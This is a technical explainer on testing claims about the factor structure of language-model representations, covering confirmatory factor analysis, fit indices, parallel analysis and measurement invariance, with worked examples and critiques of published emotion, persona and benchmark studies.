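# Testing claims about the factor structure of neural network representations

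## What a claim about factor structure says

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measured quantities by a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it for test scores and questionnaires, and researchers now make similar claims about the representations inside neural networks. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported that the emotion representations in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary mainly along two axes that approximate valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found one leading axis among the characters that a model can play. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looked inside a model for the "Big Five"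 traits from human personality research: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

A full claim about factor structure specifies the number of factors, which measured quantities reflect which factor, and how the factors correlate. It usually comes with two further claims, that the factors mean what their names suggest and that the network uses them.

### From activations to a table

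A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains thousands of numbers. A single activation has no factor structure, just as one pupil's exam results have none. Factor structure appears only across many activations, in a table whose rows are inputs or tokens and whose columns are measured quantities.

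Researchers have to decide what goes in the rows. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded the activations at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They averaged over the tokens of each story, starting from the fiftieth, and then over all the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the mean across emotions and filtered out directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, which left one row per emotion. Lu and colleagues did something similar for 275 roles, such as *jester* and *consultant*, with 1,200 replies per role. They averaged replies that played a role fully separately from replies that played it in part, which gave between 377 and 463 rows depending on the model.

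Averaging removes noise, but a table of role averages can only show how roles differ from one another. Lu and colleagues found that the main components of their role table accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat replies. They think the rest probably has to do with the content and syntax of the replies.

Rows can even be whole models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the benchmark answers of more than 4,000 language models, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looked for factors in behaviour across models. Factors from such tables describe how models differ from each other. They are not evidence about how any one network is organised inside, although the same methods can be used to study that.

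The researcher must also choose the columns. The simplest choice is the activation's own entries, one column per neuron. Another is the readings of probes, which are simple models, usually linear, trained to read a property off activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that keeping probes simple avoids trivial results, because a powerful enough probe could work the property out by itself. An inaccurate probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when telling black stones from white ones, but 99% of the time at one layer when telling "my" stones from "yours".

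Whatever fills the columns, factor analysts call each one an indicator, a measured quantity that they take to reflect a factor.

A linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space, and its reading is how far an activation extends along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis, which has several versions, is that networks encode concepts as such directions. Directions can also be used for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs to change its behaviour.

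### The factor model

The model goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even quite different ones. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) attributed this to a single general factor of intelligence, now called g.

In the notation of Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, the general version with several factors is

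x = Λξ + ε

Here x is one row of the table, a list of p indicators, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. ξ (xi) holds the values of the m factors in that row, with m smaller than p. Λ (capital lambda) is a grid of p rows and m columns that holds the loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each indicator. ε (epsilon) holds the part of each indicator that the factors leave over, and the variance of that part is the indicator's unique variance. The model assumes that the leftovers are unrelated to the factors and, in its standard form, to each other. The second assumption contains most of what the model claims, because it means that the indicators are unrelated to each other once the factors are held fixed.

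Suppose a developer claims that a model has separate factors for "confidence" and "politeness". Each row of the data is one of a few thousand replies from the model, with activations from one middle layer averaged over the reply. Three probes measure each factor. The numbers below are what the developer believes to be true.

| Indicator | What the probe reads | Loading on confidence | Loading on politeness | Unique variance |
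|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Assertive against hedged wording | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C2 | How sure the model says it is | 0.7 | 0 | 0.51 |
| C3 | Whether it will stand by its answer when the user objects | 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| P1 | Courteous against curt wording | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| P2 | Thanks and apologies | 0 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| P3 | Softened against blunt disagreement | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Suppose also that the two factors correlate at −0.3, so that politer replies tend to be a little less confident. The equation then fixes every correlation in the table. In matrix form, the correlations are ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Φ holds the correlations between factors, Ψ holds the unique variances (each equal to 1 minus the squared loading), and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For two probes of the same factor, the correlation is the product of their loadings, so C1 and C2 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, C1 and C3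 at 0.48, and C2 and C3 at 0.42. For probes of different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors, so C1 and P1 should correlate at 0.8 × (−0.3) × 0.8, or about −0.19. Six indicators have fifteen correlations among them, and the model has to produce all fifteen from seven numbers (six loadings and one factor correlation). It can therefore be wrong, and fit statistics measure the size of the mismatch.

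Requiring m to be smaller than p is harmless for exam results but less obviously safe for a neural network, which may encode more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Where this happens, which is called superposition, a short list of shared factors may be the wrong picture. Researchers often then use a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One such direction in Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Lee and colleagues note that strengthening it pushed the model's text towards the bridge.

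### Exploratory, confirmatory, and neither

Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis share the equation above but, as Peeters explains, differ in the restrictions that go with it. In an exploratory analysis, every indicator may load on every factor, and the researcher adds only enough restrictions to pick one solution out of the many that reproduce the correlations equally well. For the six probes, the researcher would estimate all twelve loadings and see whether two clean groups emerge. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes the structure in advance, so the six zeros in the table above are part of the hypothesis and the data can contradict them.

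*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* is an exploratory study that took the number of factors from the data and then rotated the solution towards a pattern in which each factor has a few large loadings and many small ones. Hardy and colleagues took a confirmatory approach, specifying six rival structures beforehand. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) used both methods, starting with the confirmatory one. Five language models answered a questionnaire about how students manage their own learning, for which earlier work had proposed first five factors and later four. Neither structure fitted any model's answers well, so the researchers ran exploratory analyses to look for the reasons. That order is sound, but the reverse order needs fresh data for a real test, because a structure derived from a dataset will tend to fit that same dataset.

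The emotion and persona teams both used principal component analysis (PCA) rather than either of these methods. PCA finds the weighted sums of the columns that capture as much of the total variance as possible. In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) insist that PCA differs from factor analysis. It has no separate term for unique variance, so each component mixes what the indicators share with what is peculiar to each, including random error. They add that PCA, unlike a factor model, cannot be tested, and that it typically overstates loadings and understates correlations between factors.

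The first principal component overstates how much variance the three confidence probes share. The probes have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The component accounts for about 66% of their variance, with loadings of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.77, but the factor behind those correlations accounts for only 50%, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

Preacher and MacCallum took their title from a cautionary tale published in 1967, in which a fictional analyst measures 63 metal boxes in eleven ways. All eleven measurements derive from five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The analyst runs PCA, keeps the three components that pass a common rule of thumb, and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. These components account for 90.7% of the variance, but they are wrong, because "intensity" combines density and cost per pound, which are unrelated. The tale was meant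 as a warning against exploratory factor analysis, but Preacher and MacCallum instead blame the analyst's choices, including the use of PCA.

PCA is still a reasonable summary. Sofroniew and colleagues present their two axes only as a sanity check, and say that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show something similar. But finding that the first two components look like valence and arousal doesn't show that the model's emotions have two factors.

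### Five parts of one claim

The developer's sentence about confidence and politeness contains at least five statements:

1. Two factors lie behind the six probes.
2. C1, C2 and C3 reflect only confidence, and P1, P2 and P3 only politeness.
3. The two factors are separate, in the sense that they correlate weakly or not at all.
4. The first factor really is confidence and the second really is politeness.
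5. The network uses both when it produces replies.

The claimed number of factors can be too high or too low. A single factor, perhaps formality, might underlie all six probes, or there might be a third factor, such as reply length, in addition to the two. Published claims often leave the number untested. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the voice of 406 fictional characters, then looked for directions in the activations that correspond to the five scores. The number five came from the questionnaire. Finding a direction for each score would not show that five factors organise the activations, because a researcher could look for directions for seven or thirty scores in the same way. In the emotion study, the first two components explained 26% and 15% of the variance, which leaves more than half to other components.

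A claim can have the right number of factors but assign some indicators to the wrong ones. A phrase like "I may be mistaken, but" expresses less confidence and is also polite, so C1 could well load on both factors. It would then be false that C1 has a zero loading on politeness, but most of the claim would still hold.

The third statement depends on the meaning of "separate", which developers rarely specify. It might mean that the factors are uncorrelated, or only that they are not identical. Most people would accept two factors if the correlation were −0.3, but at −0.95 there is in practice one factor, with confident replies at one end and polite ones at the other. Hardy and colleagues found that the assumed relationship between factors can matter a lot. Of their six structures for benchmark results, the one in which each benchmark had its own independent factor showed the most misfit on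 a standard index.

The correlations don't show whether a factor has the right name. If the texts used to train the confidence probes happened to pair assertive speakers with short sentences, the common factor might be brevity, and all fifteen correlations would be the same. Lu and colleagues named their components by looking at which roles lay at either end, and they put question marks after their labels for the third component, which differed between models. Sofroniew and colleagues compared their components with human ratings, which were available for 45 of their emotions. The first component correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. These results support the names, more strongly for valence than for arousal, but they don't show how many factors there are.

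The last statement is about cause. A probe can pick up information that the network computes but never uses, which is why *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* treats interventions as an important check. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style Elo scores. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. These effects are large, but the experiment steered with vectors for single emotions rather than along the valence component, so it supports only indirectly the claim that the model uses that factor. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing an axis. They took the difference between the model's default activation and the average over roles, a direction close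 to their first component, and found that pushing activations away from the default end made the models more likely to take on other characters completely. A similar test of the invented claim would add the confidence direction during a reply and check that the wording becomes more assertive while its politeness doesn't change.

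## Fitting a hypothesised structure and measuring its misfit

Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) can test the first three parts of the developer's claim about confidence and politeness: how many factors there are, which probes reflect which factor, and how the factors correlate. The researcher works out the correlations the claim implies, compares them with those in the data, and checks whether a rival claim fits better.

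### From a claim to implied correlations

The rows and the six probes, C1 to C3 and P1 to P3, are the same as before. To keep the arithmetic short, let all six loadings be 0.8 and the factor correlation be 0.3 instead of −0.3. The sign does not affect the results below.

The researcher sets six loadings to zero, as the claim requires, and lets the fitting procedure estimate the other six. Each factor also needs a unit, because doubling a factor's values and halving its loadings would leave every implied correlation unchanged. Researchers usually give each factor a variance of 1. That leaves thirteen unknowns: six loadings, six unique variances and the correlation between the factors.

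The formula ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ combines these thirteen numbers into the implied covariance matrix, which contains the variances and covariances the indicators would have if the claim were true. With the values above, two probes of the same factor should correlate at 0.64, and two probes of different factors at 0.192.

The data supply 21 numbers (6 variances and 15 covariances) for estimating the model's 13 unknowns. The difference, 8, is the model's degrees of freedom (df), the number of independent ways the data could contradict the claim. A model with three probes and one factor has zero degrees of freedom, because it has six unknowns and six observed numbers. It will reproduce almost any three correlations exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for a factor.

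The researcher can rule out a single factor here before fitting anything. The probes are numbered 1 to 6, with the confidence probes first. Under one factor, every correlation is the product of two loadings, so r12·r45 and r14·r25 are both products of the same four loadings, and their difference must be zero. In the example it is 0.64 × 0.64 − 0.192 × 0.192 = 0.373, so a single factor could not produce these correlations.

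Statisticians call such differences tetrads. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2012) used them to search for groups of indicators that share a single common cause. Any four indicators have three tetrads. All three are zero if the four indicators share one factor, and only one is zero if two belong to one factor and two to another. But all three are also zero if three indicators belong to one factor and the fourth to another, so C1, C2, C3 and P1 would look like one-factor data. Telling the claims apart therefore takes two probes from each side. Silva and colleagues ask for at least three "pure" indicators per factor, meaning indicators that depend on that factor alone and have no other link to each other.

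### Measuring the misfit

Real data never match the implied matrix exactly, if only because of sampling error. The fitting procedure looks for the thirteen values that bring the implied covariance matrix, Σ, as close as possible to the observed one, S. The most common measure of closeness comes from maximum likelihood:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

The vertical bars denote a determinant, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and p is the number of indicators. F is zero when the two matrices are identical and grows as they diverge. Multiplying its smallest value by the number of rows less one gives the chi-square statistic:

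χ² = (N − 1)F

If the claim is true, the rows are independent, and the indicators follow a normal distribution, χ² is on average about equal to the degrees of freedom. With 8 degrees of freedom, it then exceeds 15.5 in 5% of samples, so researchers conventionally reject the model when χ² is above that value.

Three other indices describe how large the misfit is:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

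CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

SRMR = √[average of (observed correlation − implied correlation)²]

RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom. CFI, the comparative fit index, is the proportion of a baseline model's misfit that the hypothesised model removes. In the baseline model, which has statistics χ²₀ and df₀, no indicators correlate. In both formulas, negative values of χ² − df count as zero. SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is roughly the typical error in a correlation across all 21 entries in this example.

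Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the conventional cut-offs. A model is acceptable if CFI is at least 0.90 and RMSEA and SRMR are at most 0.10, and excellent if CFI is at least 0.95 and the other two are at most 0.06. Other authors use different cut-offs.

The table below gives the indices for two cases. In the first, the two-factor claim is nearly right, but the unique parts of C1 and P1 correlate at 0.14, perhaps because both probes respond slightly to reply length. This raises the correlation between C1 and P1, one of fifteen, from 0.19 to 0.24. In the second, the data follow the two-factor claim exactly, but the researcher fits a single factor.

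| Fitted model | Misfit F | df | Expected χ², N = 300 | Expected χ², N = 100,000 | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, with one small flaw | 0.01 | 8 | 11 | 1,008 | 0.035 | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| One factor, where there are two | 1.09 | 9 | about 330 | about 109,000 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

The single-factor model fails by every measure. Its best solution loads about 0.79 on the probes of one group and 0.32 on the other three probes. It therefore implies correlations of about 0.10 within the second group, where the true value is 0.64.

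The nearly correct model has a flaw of the same size in both samples, but it passes the chi-square test about four times in five with 300 replies and has no chance of passing with 100,000. Studies of people rarely have 100,000 respondents, but a researcher can generate that many replies from a language model over a weekend. The chi-square test will reject any model that is even slightly wrong if the sample is large enough, and will pass quite poor models if it is small enough. The population RMSEA is 0.035 at both sample sizes, which makes it more useful than the chi-square test for activations. It doesn't show where the flaw is, so a researcher who cares about C1 in particular should also look at the individual residuals (observed minus implied correlations).

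Fit indices can also disagree. *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) scored the standard Big Five structure on 25 questionnaire items, using 19,719 human responses. RMSEA was acceptable at 0.072, but CFI was too low at 0.767. The two figures are compatible because questionnaire items correlate weakly. Even a baseline model with no correlations would have an RMSEA of only about 0.14, which leaves little misfit for the five factors to remove. The published indices also imply 275 degrees of freedom, the count for five uncorrelated factors, so some of the misfit may come from requiring the factors to be uncorrelated and not from how the items are grouped. If the best-known factor structure in psychology can miss a cut-off in human data, a similar result for a language model would not by itself show that the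 model lacks the five traits.

A search algorithm found a structure in the same data that fitted better, with an RMSEA of 0.054 and a CFI of 0.874. This is a reason to fit rival models even when the favoured one looks adequate. For the developer's claim, obvious rivals are a single factor, a two-factor model that lets C1 load on both factors, and a model with an extra factor for reply length. The researcher should name them before seeing the data, since a model found by searching the data has already been selected for fitting it well.

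### What activations break

The chi-square test assumes that the rows are independent, that the indicators' unique parts are unrelated to each other, and that the data are normally distributed. All three assumptions are doubtful for activations.

Suppose the researcher uses tokens as rows, with 200 tokens from each of 500 replies. The 100,000 rows are not independent, because tokens from the same reply share a topic, a tone and most of their context. The standard correction in survey statistics for the precision of an average divides the number of rows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 40.8, so the 100,000 tokens give an average about as precise as 2,450 independent tokens would. The correction for a covariance will differ somewhat, but a chi-square computed with N = 100,000 would still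 be far too large.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends deciding on the unit of analysis in advance. If the claim is about replies, the researcher can average over the tokens in each reply and treat the reply as one row. If it is about tokens, one remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole replies instead of single tokens. The researcher draws 500 replies at random with replacement, keeps all their tokens, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the loadings and fit indices would vary with a different set of replies. If many replies answer the same prompt, it is better to resample prompts.

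Raw neurons make doubtful indicators, partly because there are so many of them. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million variances and covariances. If the data have fewer rows than neurons, the observed covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, and the maximum likelihood formula above is undefined. The table of 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues built would have this problem. A more basic problem is that claims about factors rarely include predictions about individual neurons. The developer has a view on whether a probe for hedged wording should load on politeness, but not on whether neuron 2,117 should, and without such views there are no zero loadings to test. Neurons that respond to many unrelated things would also fail the purity condition.

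Probes are better, since the researcher can design each one to reflect a particular factor. But all the probes' readings are weighted sums of the same activation, so two probes that point in similar directions will have correlated readings even if the activations have no structure. In structureless activations, where every direction varies equally and independently, the correlation between two readings equals the cosine of the angle between the probes. Three confidence probes with pairwise cosines of 0.64 would then have readings that correlate at 0.64, and the two-factor model could fit noise perfectly. A good fit therefore means little until the researcher has compared it with the fit the same probes would give on structureless activations.

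If the researcher trains C1 and P1 on the same set of dialogues, both probes may pick up quirks of that set, and their unique parts will correlate, which is the flaw in the first row of the table above. If C1, C2 and C3 are all trained on the same dialogues, the quirks may look like a confidence factor. To avoid this, the researcher can train each probe on a separate set of items (debates for one, quiz answers for another) and take the readings for the factor analysis from replies that weren't used to train any of them. Some overlap between probes will remain, but it won't come from shared training examples.

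Even then, some unique parts will probably correlate. A researcher can account for this in CFA by adding a parameter for a particular pair, which uses up one degree of freedom. Standard software computes a modification index for each pair, an estimate of how much χ² would fall if the researcher added that parameter. If the researcher keeps adding parameters until the model fits, the analysis is no longer confirmatory. Hardy and colleagues used these indices more carefully in their benchmark study, computing them over many random subsets of the test items and looking for links that recurred.

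Activations can also contain occasional extreme values, which make sample covariances vary more from sample to sample than they would under a normal distribution. For example, if the six readings followed a multivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has moderately heavy tails, χ² for a correct model would average about 16 instead of 8, and the test would reject that model nearly half the time. Most CFA software offers a corrected statistic for non-normal data, and the bootstrap also helps.

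Non-normality mainly damages the test of fit and does less harm to the recovered structure. Dong and colleagues point out that the constraints a structure places on covariances depend on linearity, not normality. In their simulations with 1,000 rows, replacing normal noise with uniform noise lowered the accuracy of the recovered structure (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.82 to 0.79. Making the relations mildly non-linear lowered it to 0.71. Uniform noise has light tails, though, so this is only indirect evidence about activations.

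### Comparing models and checkpoints

Developers often want to compare factors between systems, for example to say that fine-tuning made a model less confident. Such a comparison assumes that the indicators measure the same thing in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain how to test it. They write each indicator as

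Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where λᵢ is the loading, as before, and αᵢ is the intercept, the average reading when the factor is at zero. Full invariance means that, for any given value of the factor, the readings have the same distribution in every group.

Researchers test measurement invariance in steps. They fit the same pattern of zero and non-zero loadings to both groups, then require the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. For the six probes and two checkpoints, equal loadings add four degrees of freedom, because they impose six equalities but allow the variances of the two factors to differ in the second checkpoint. Equal intercepts add another four, because they impose six more equalities but free the two factor means. At each step the researcher checks how much worse the fit becomes. With four degrees of freedom, a rise in χ² of more than 9.5 is significant at the 5% level, although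 the earlier warning about very large samples applies too.

Comparing averages requires the last step. Suppose confidence falls by half a standard deviation after fine-tuning. With equal loadings of 0.8 and equal intercepts, the readings of C1, C2 and C3 should each fall by 0.4. If C1 instead falls by 0.9 and the other two don't change, the fine-tuned model has probably just learned to hedge its wording. The average of the three probes would still fall by 0.3, which the developer might well report as a loss of confidence. Lin notes that researchers may need to establish invariance whenever they compare scores across models, versions of a model or families of prompts.

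Two separately trained models have no common set of neurons, so to compare their activations the researcher has to train a probe for each model on the same labelled texts. The probe readings also need a common scale before their loadings and intercepts can be compared. Standardising the readings separately in each model would set every mean to zero and remove the difference under study. Two checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare because the same probe can be applied to both. But the direction that the network uses for confidence may have shifted between them, in which case a lower loading would show that the probe was out of date rather than that confidence had become less coherent.

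Sühr and colleagues give an example of failed invariance between people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The questionnaire item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that factor is 0.60 in a human sample but 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4, so the factor accounts for about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and 6% in the model's. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way in every run. Their estimates come from principal component analysis rather than CFA, so the example is more an illustration than a formal test of invariance.

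### Published uses on model outputs

Published CFA studies of language models analyse the models' benchmark answers and questionnaire responses. No study appears to have fitted a standard CFA to hidden activations and reported fit indices, although one could exist under another name. The work on outputs is still useful because some of the same difficulties arise with activations.

Hardy and colleagues compared their six structures on answers to individual questions from six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They computed RMSEA and also measured how well each structure predicted held-out answers, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

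| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| An independent factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six independent benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

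The structure with the best RMSEA was among the worst at prediction. It is the most flexible of the six, and Hardy and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on fit rather than a serious description. They prefer the general factor plus six independent factors, which did well on both measures. The independent factors in the top row predicted just as well despite having the worst RMSEA, perhaps because predicting an answer mostly requires knowing how a model does on that same benchmark.

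Their most useful check was to shuffle the questions at random among the six benchmarks and refit the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, so their good fit in the original analysis can't have depended much on the benchmark labels being right. A developer who reported only an RMSEA of 0.05 for six named abilities would therefore have shown very little about those abilities. Some pairs of questions also stayed correlated under every structure, and all six structures underestimated how strongly the benchmarks are related.

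One weakness of the study is that many of its roughly 4,000 rows are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates precision and biases the results towards the dominant model families. They control for it explicitly in their later analyses, but not in the CFA.

Kearns used the same leaderboard in a master's thesis, taking the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The factor models were exploratory, with five factors, but the thesis reports the full set of fit indices. The best-fitting version had an RMSEA of 0.062, an SRMR of 0.011 and a CFI of 0.984. Five factors and 19 indicators leave 86 degrees of freedom, and the model's χ² of 1,547 is far above the corresponding 5% limit of about 109. The chi-square test therefore rejects a model whose fit is good or excellent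 by the other indices.

Kearns suspected that a dominant factor in such data is a proxy for model size. In the plain analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then added model size as a cause of the factors and transformed the scores to allow for their flattening near the guessing rate and near 100%. The largest factor's share fell to 41%. However, the transformation alone gave nearly the same result, so the drop seems to have come from rescaling the scores rather than adjusting for size. A factor structure can therefore depend on the scale of the indicators, which matters for probes because their output can be either a probability or a raw score.

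The thesis also describes a 2024 confirmatory study by Ilić and Gignac. They started with 3,862 leaderboard models and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained, which was sensible because near-duplicates are not independent observations. They took their hypothesised factors, including reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, from a theory of human abilities. They could not get a model with those factors to fit acceptably, and settled on a two-factor model with a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. Because they chose this model after the planned structure had failed, it needs to be confirmed on other data.

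Questionnaires have given even less support to human factor structures. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire measures six general traits with 60 items, and the other measures four "dark" traits such as sadism. On the general questionnaire, the human answers fitted the expected six factors only moderately (RMSEA 0.07, SRMR 0.08, CFI 0.75).

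None of the models yielded a usable fit. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. The fit for GPT-3.5 Turbo produced factor correlations greater than 1, which is impossible, and the fit for GPT-4 did not converge. Exploratory analyses gave mostly arbitrary factors, the first of which consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Without an acceptable structure in each group, Peereboom and colleagues could not test invariance.

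Average scores alone would not have revealed any of this. In people, honesty correlates negatively with the dark traits, and GPT-4's average scores showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A researcher who looked only at the averages might have taken this as evidence that the questionnaires work on GPT-4.

These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The result is also limited because each row of data was another run of one model on the same questions, so the answers varied only through random sampling and its temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. Peereboom and colleagues treat a model as a population of respondents, but they accept that it may be more like a single person, in which case repeated runs would lack the variation that a factor analysis of traits needs.

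## How many factors there are, and what chance would produce

In a confirmatory analysis, researchers choose the number of factors in advance. If theory doesn't supply that number, they usually look at each principal component's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance the component accounts for. With p indicators, each of variance 1, the eigenvalues add up to p. If the indicators were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be close to 1 in a very large sample.

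### Elbows and thresholds

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The researcher looks for an elbow, where a steep fall turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used this method on 385 trait directions from a language model. The first component accounted for 37% of the variance, the second for 22% and the third for less than 10%, so the paper describes two components as dominant. They resemble the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 in people's judgments of trait words. This resemblance supports the names of the two axes more than the claim that there are only two. If the third component accounted for 9%, for example, it would still explain as much variance as about 35 average traits.

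Other researchers keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance. To reach 70%, Lu and colleagues needed 4 of 448 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 of 463 in Qwen 3 32B, and 19 of 377 in Llama 3.3 70B. They describe this "persona space" as fairly low-dimensional, which is reasonable because 70% would take more than 200 components if the role averages were noise spread evenly over all directions.

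But these counts don't show that the three models have 4, 8 and 19 persona factors. Suppose there are 400 components and the variance of the k-th is proportional to 1/k^1.5. This curve has no elbow, yet the first five components account for 70% of the total variance. If the variance falls a little more slowly, as 1/k^1.25, reaching 70% takes 16. Counts like those for the three models could therefore come from smooth curves of slightly different steepness. They also depend on the list of roles, since adding more roles like ghost and leviathan to the 275 would increase the variance of whichever component separates them from roles like consultant.

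Agreement between models is better evidence. Lu and colleagues correlated the positions of the roles on each component across models. For the first component, every pair of models correlated above 0.92. For the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but neither correlated above 0.61 with Gemma. For the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs. These results support one axis common to all three models and a second common to two, though a model may also have real factors that the others lack.

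### Parallel analysis

Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of data that have no factors. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* used it as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix.
2. Simulate 500 datasets of independent normal numbers, with as many rows and columns as the real data.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the largest simulated eigenvalue, then of the second largest, and so on.
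4. Keep factors, in order, for as long as each real eigenvalue exceeds the simulated value of the same rank.

Kaiser's older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. It tends to keep too many, because sampling error alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. With 80 rows and 40 unrelated columns, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 2.7.

Parallel analysis has two common forms. The PCA form uses the correlation matrix with ones on the diagonal. The common-factor form, which the agent study used, replaces each 1 with an estimate of the variance that the indicator shares with the others, in both the real and the simulated data.

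The table below applies these rules to the claim about confidence and politeness. Every case has two factors with three probes each, and all six probes have the same loading. The counts are what a researcher should expect with 1,000 independent replies.

| Loading | Factor correlation | Variance of first three components | Components for 70% | Parallel analysis, PCA form | Parallel analysis, common-factor form |
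|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 48%, 28%, 6% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 29%, 21%, 13% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 76%, 11%, 3% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the probes are noisier, so the 70% rule counts some of their unique variance as components. In the third row, the factors overlap heavily. The second eigenvalue is 0.68, but noise alone would give about 1.06, so the PCA form drops the second factor. The common-factor form first removes most of the unique variance. The second eigenvalue is then 0.41, compared with about 0.06 for noise, so it keeps the second factor.

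Parallel analysis can keep too many factors when applied to activations, because it simulates independent rows and tokens are not independent. If 100,000 tokens carry about as much information as 2,450 independent ones, simulating 100,000 rows gives eigenvalues that are too small. The simulated data should also go through any selection applied to the real data. The agent study first reduced 318 features to 79 by keeping those that were stable and distinguished between models, but did not apply an equivalent step to its simulated datasets. This probably did little harm because the study judged each feature separately, though a filter that favoured correlated features would produce factors from noise.

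### Three factors or two

Even careful use of several criteria may not settle how many factors there are. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for factors in eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each language model's ability on each benchmark and factor-analysed the abilities of the 134 models with complete data. They also fitted factors directly to the models' answers on about 5,000 individual items.

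| Criterion | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFI of at least 0.95 | Benchmark abilities | 3 factors |
| Parallel analysis, common-factor form | Benchmark abilities | 3 factors |
| Parallel analysis, PCA form | Benchmark abilities | 2 factors |
| RMSEA below 0.06 | Benchmark abilities | No solution passes |
| BIC, which penalises extra parameters | Single items | 2 factors |
| Parallel analysis with shuffled answers | Single items | At most 22 components |

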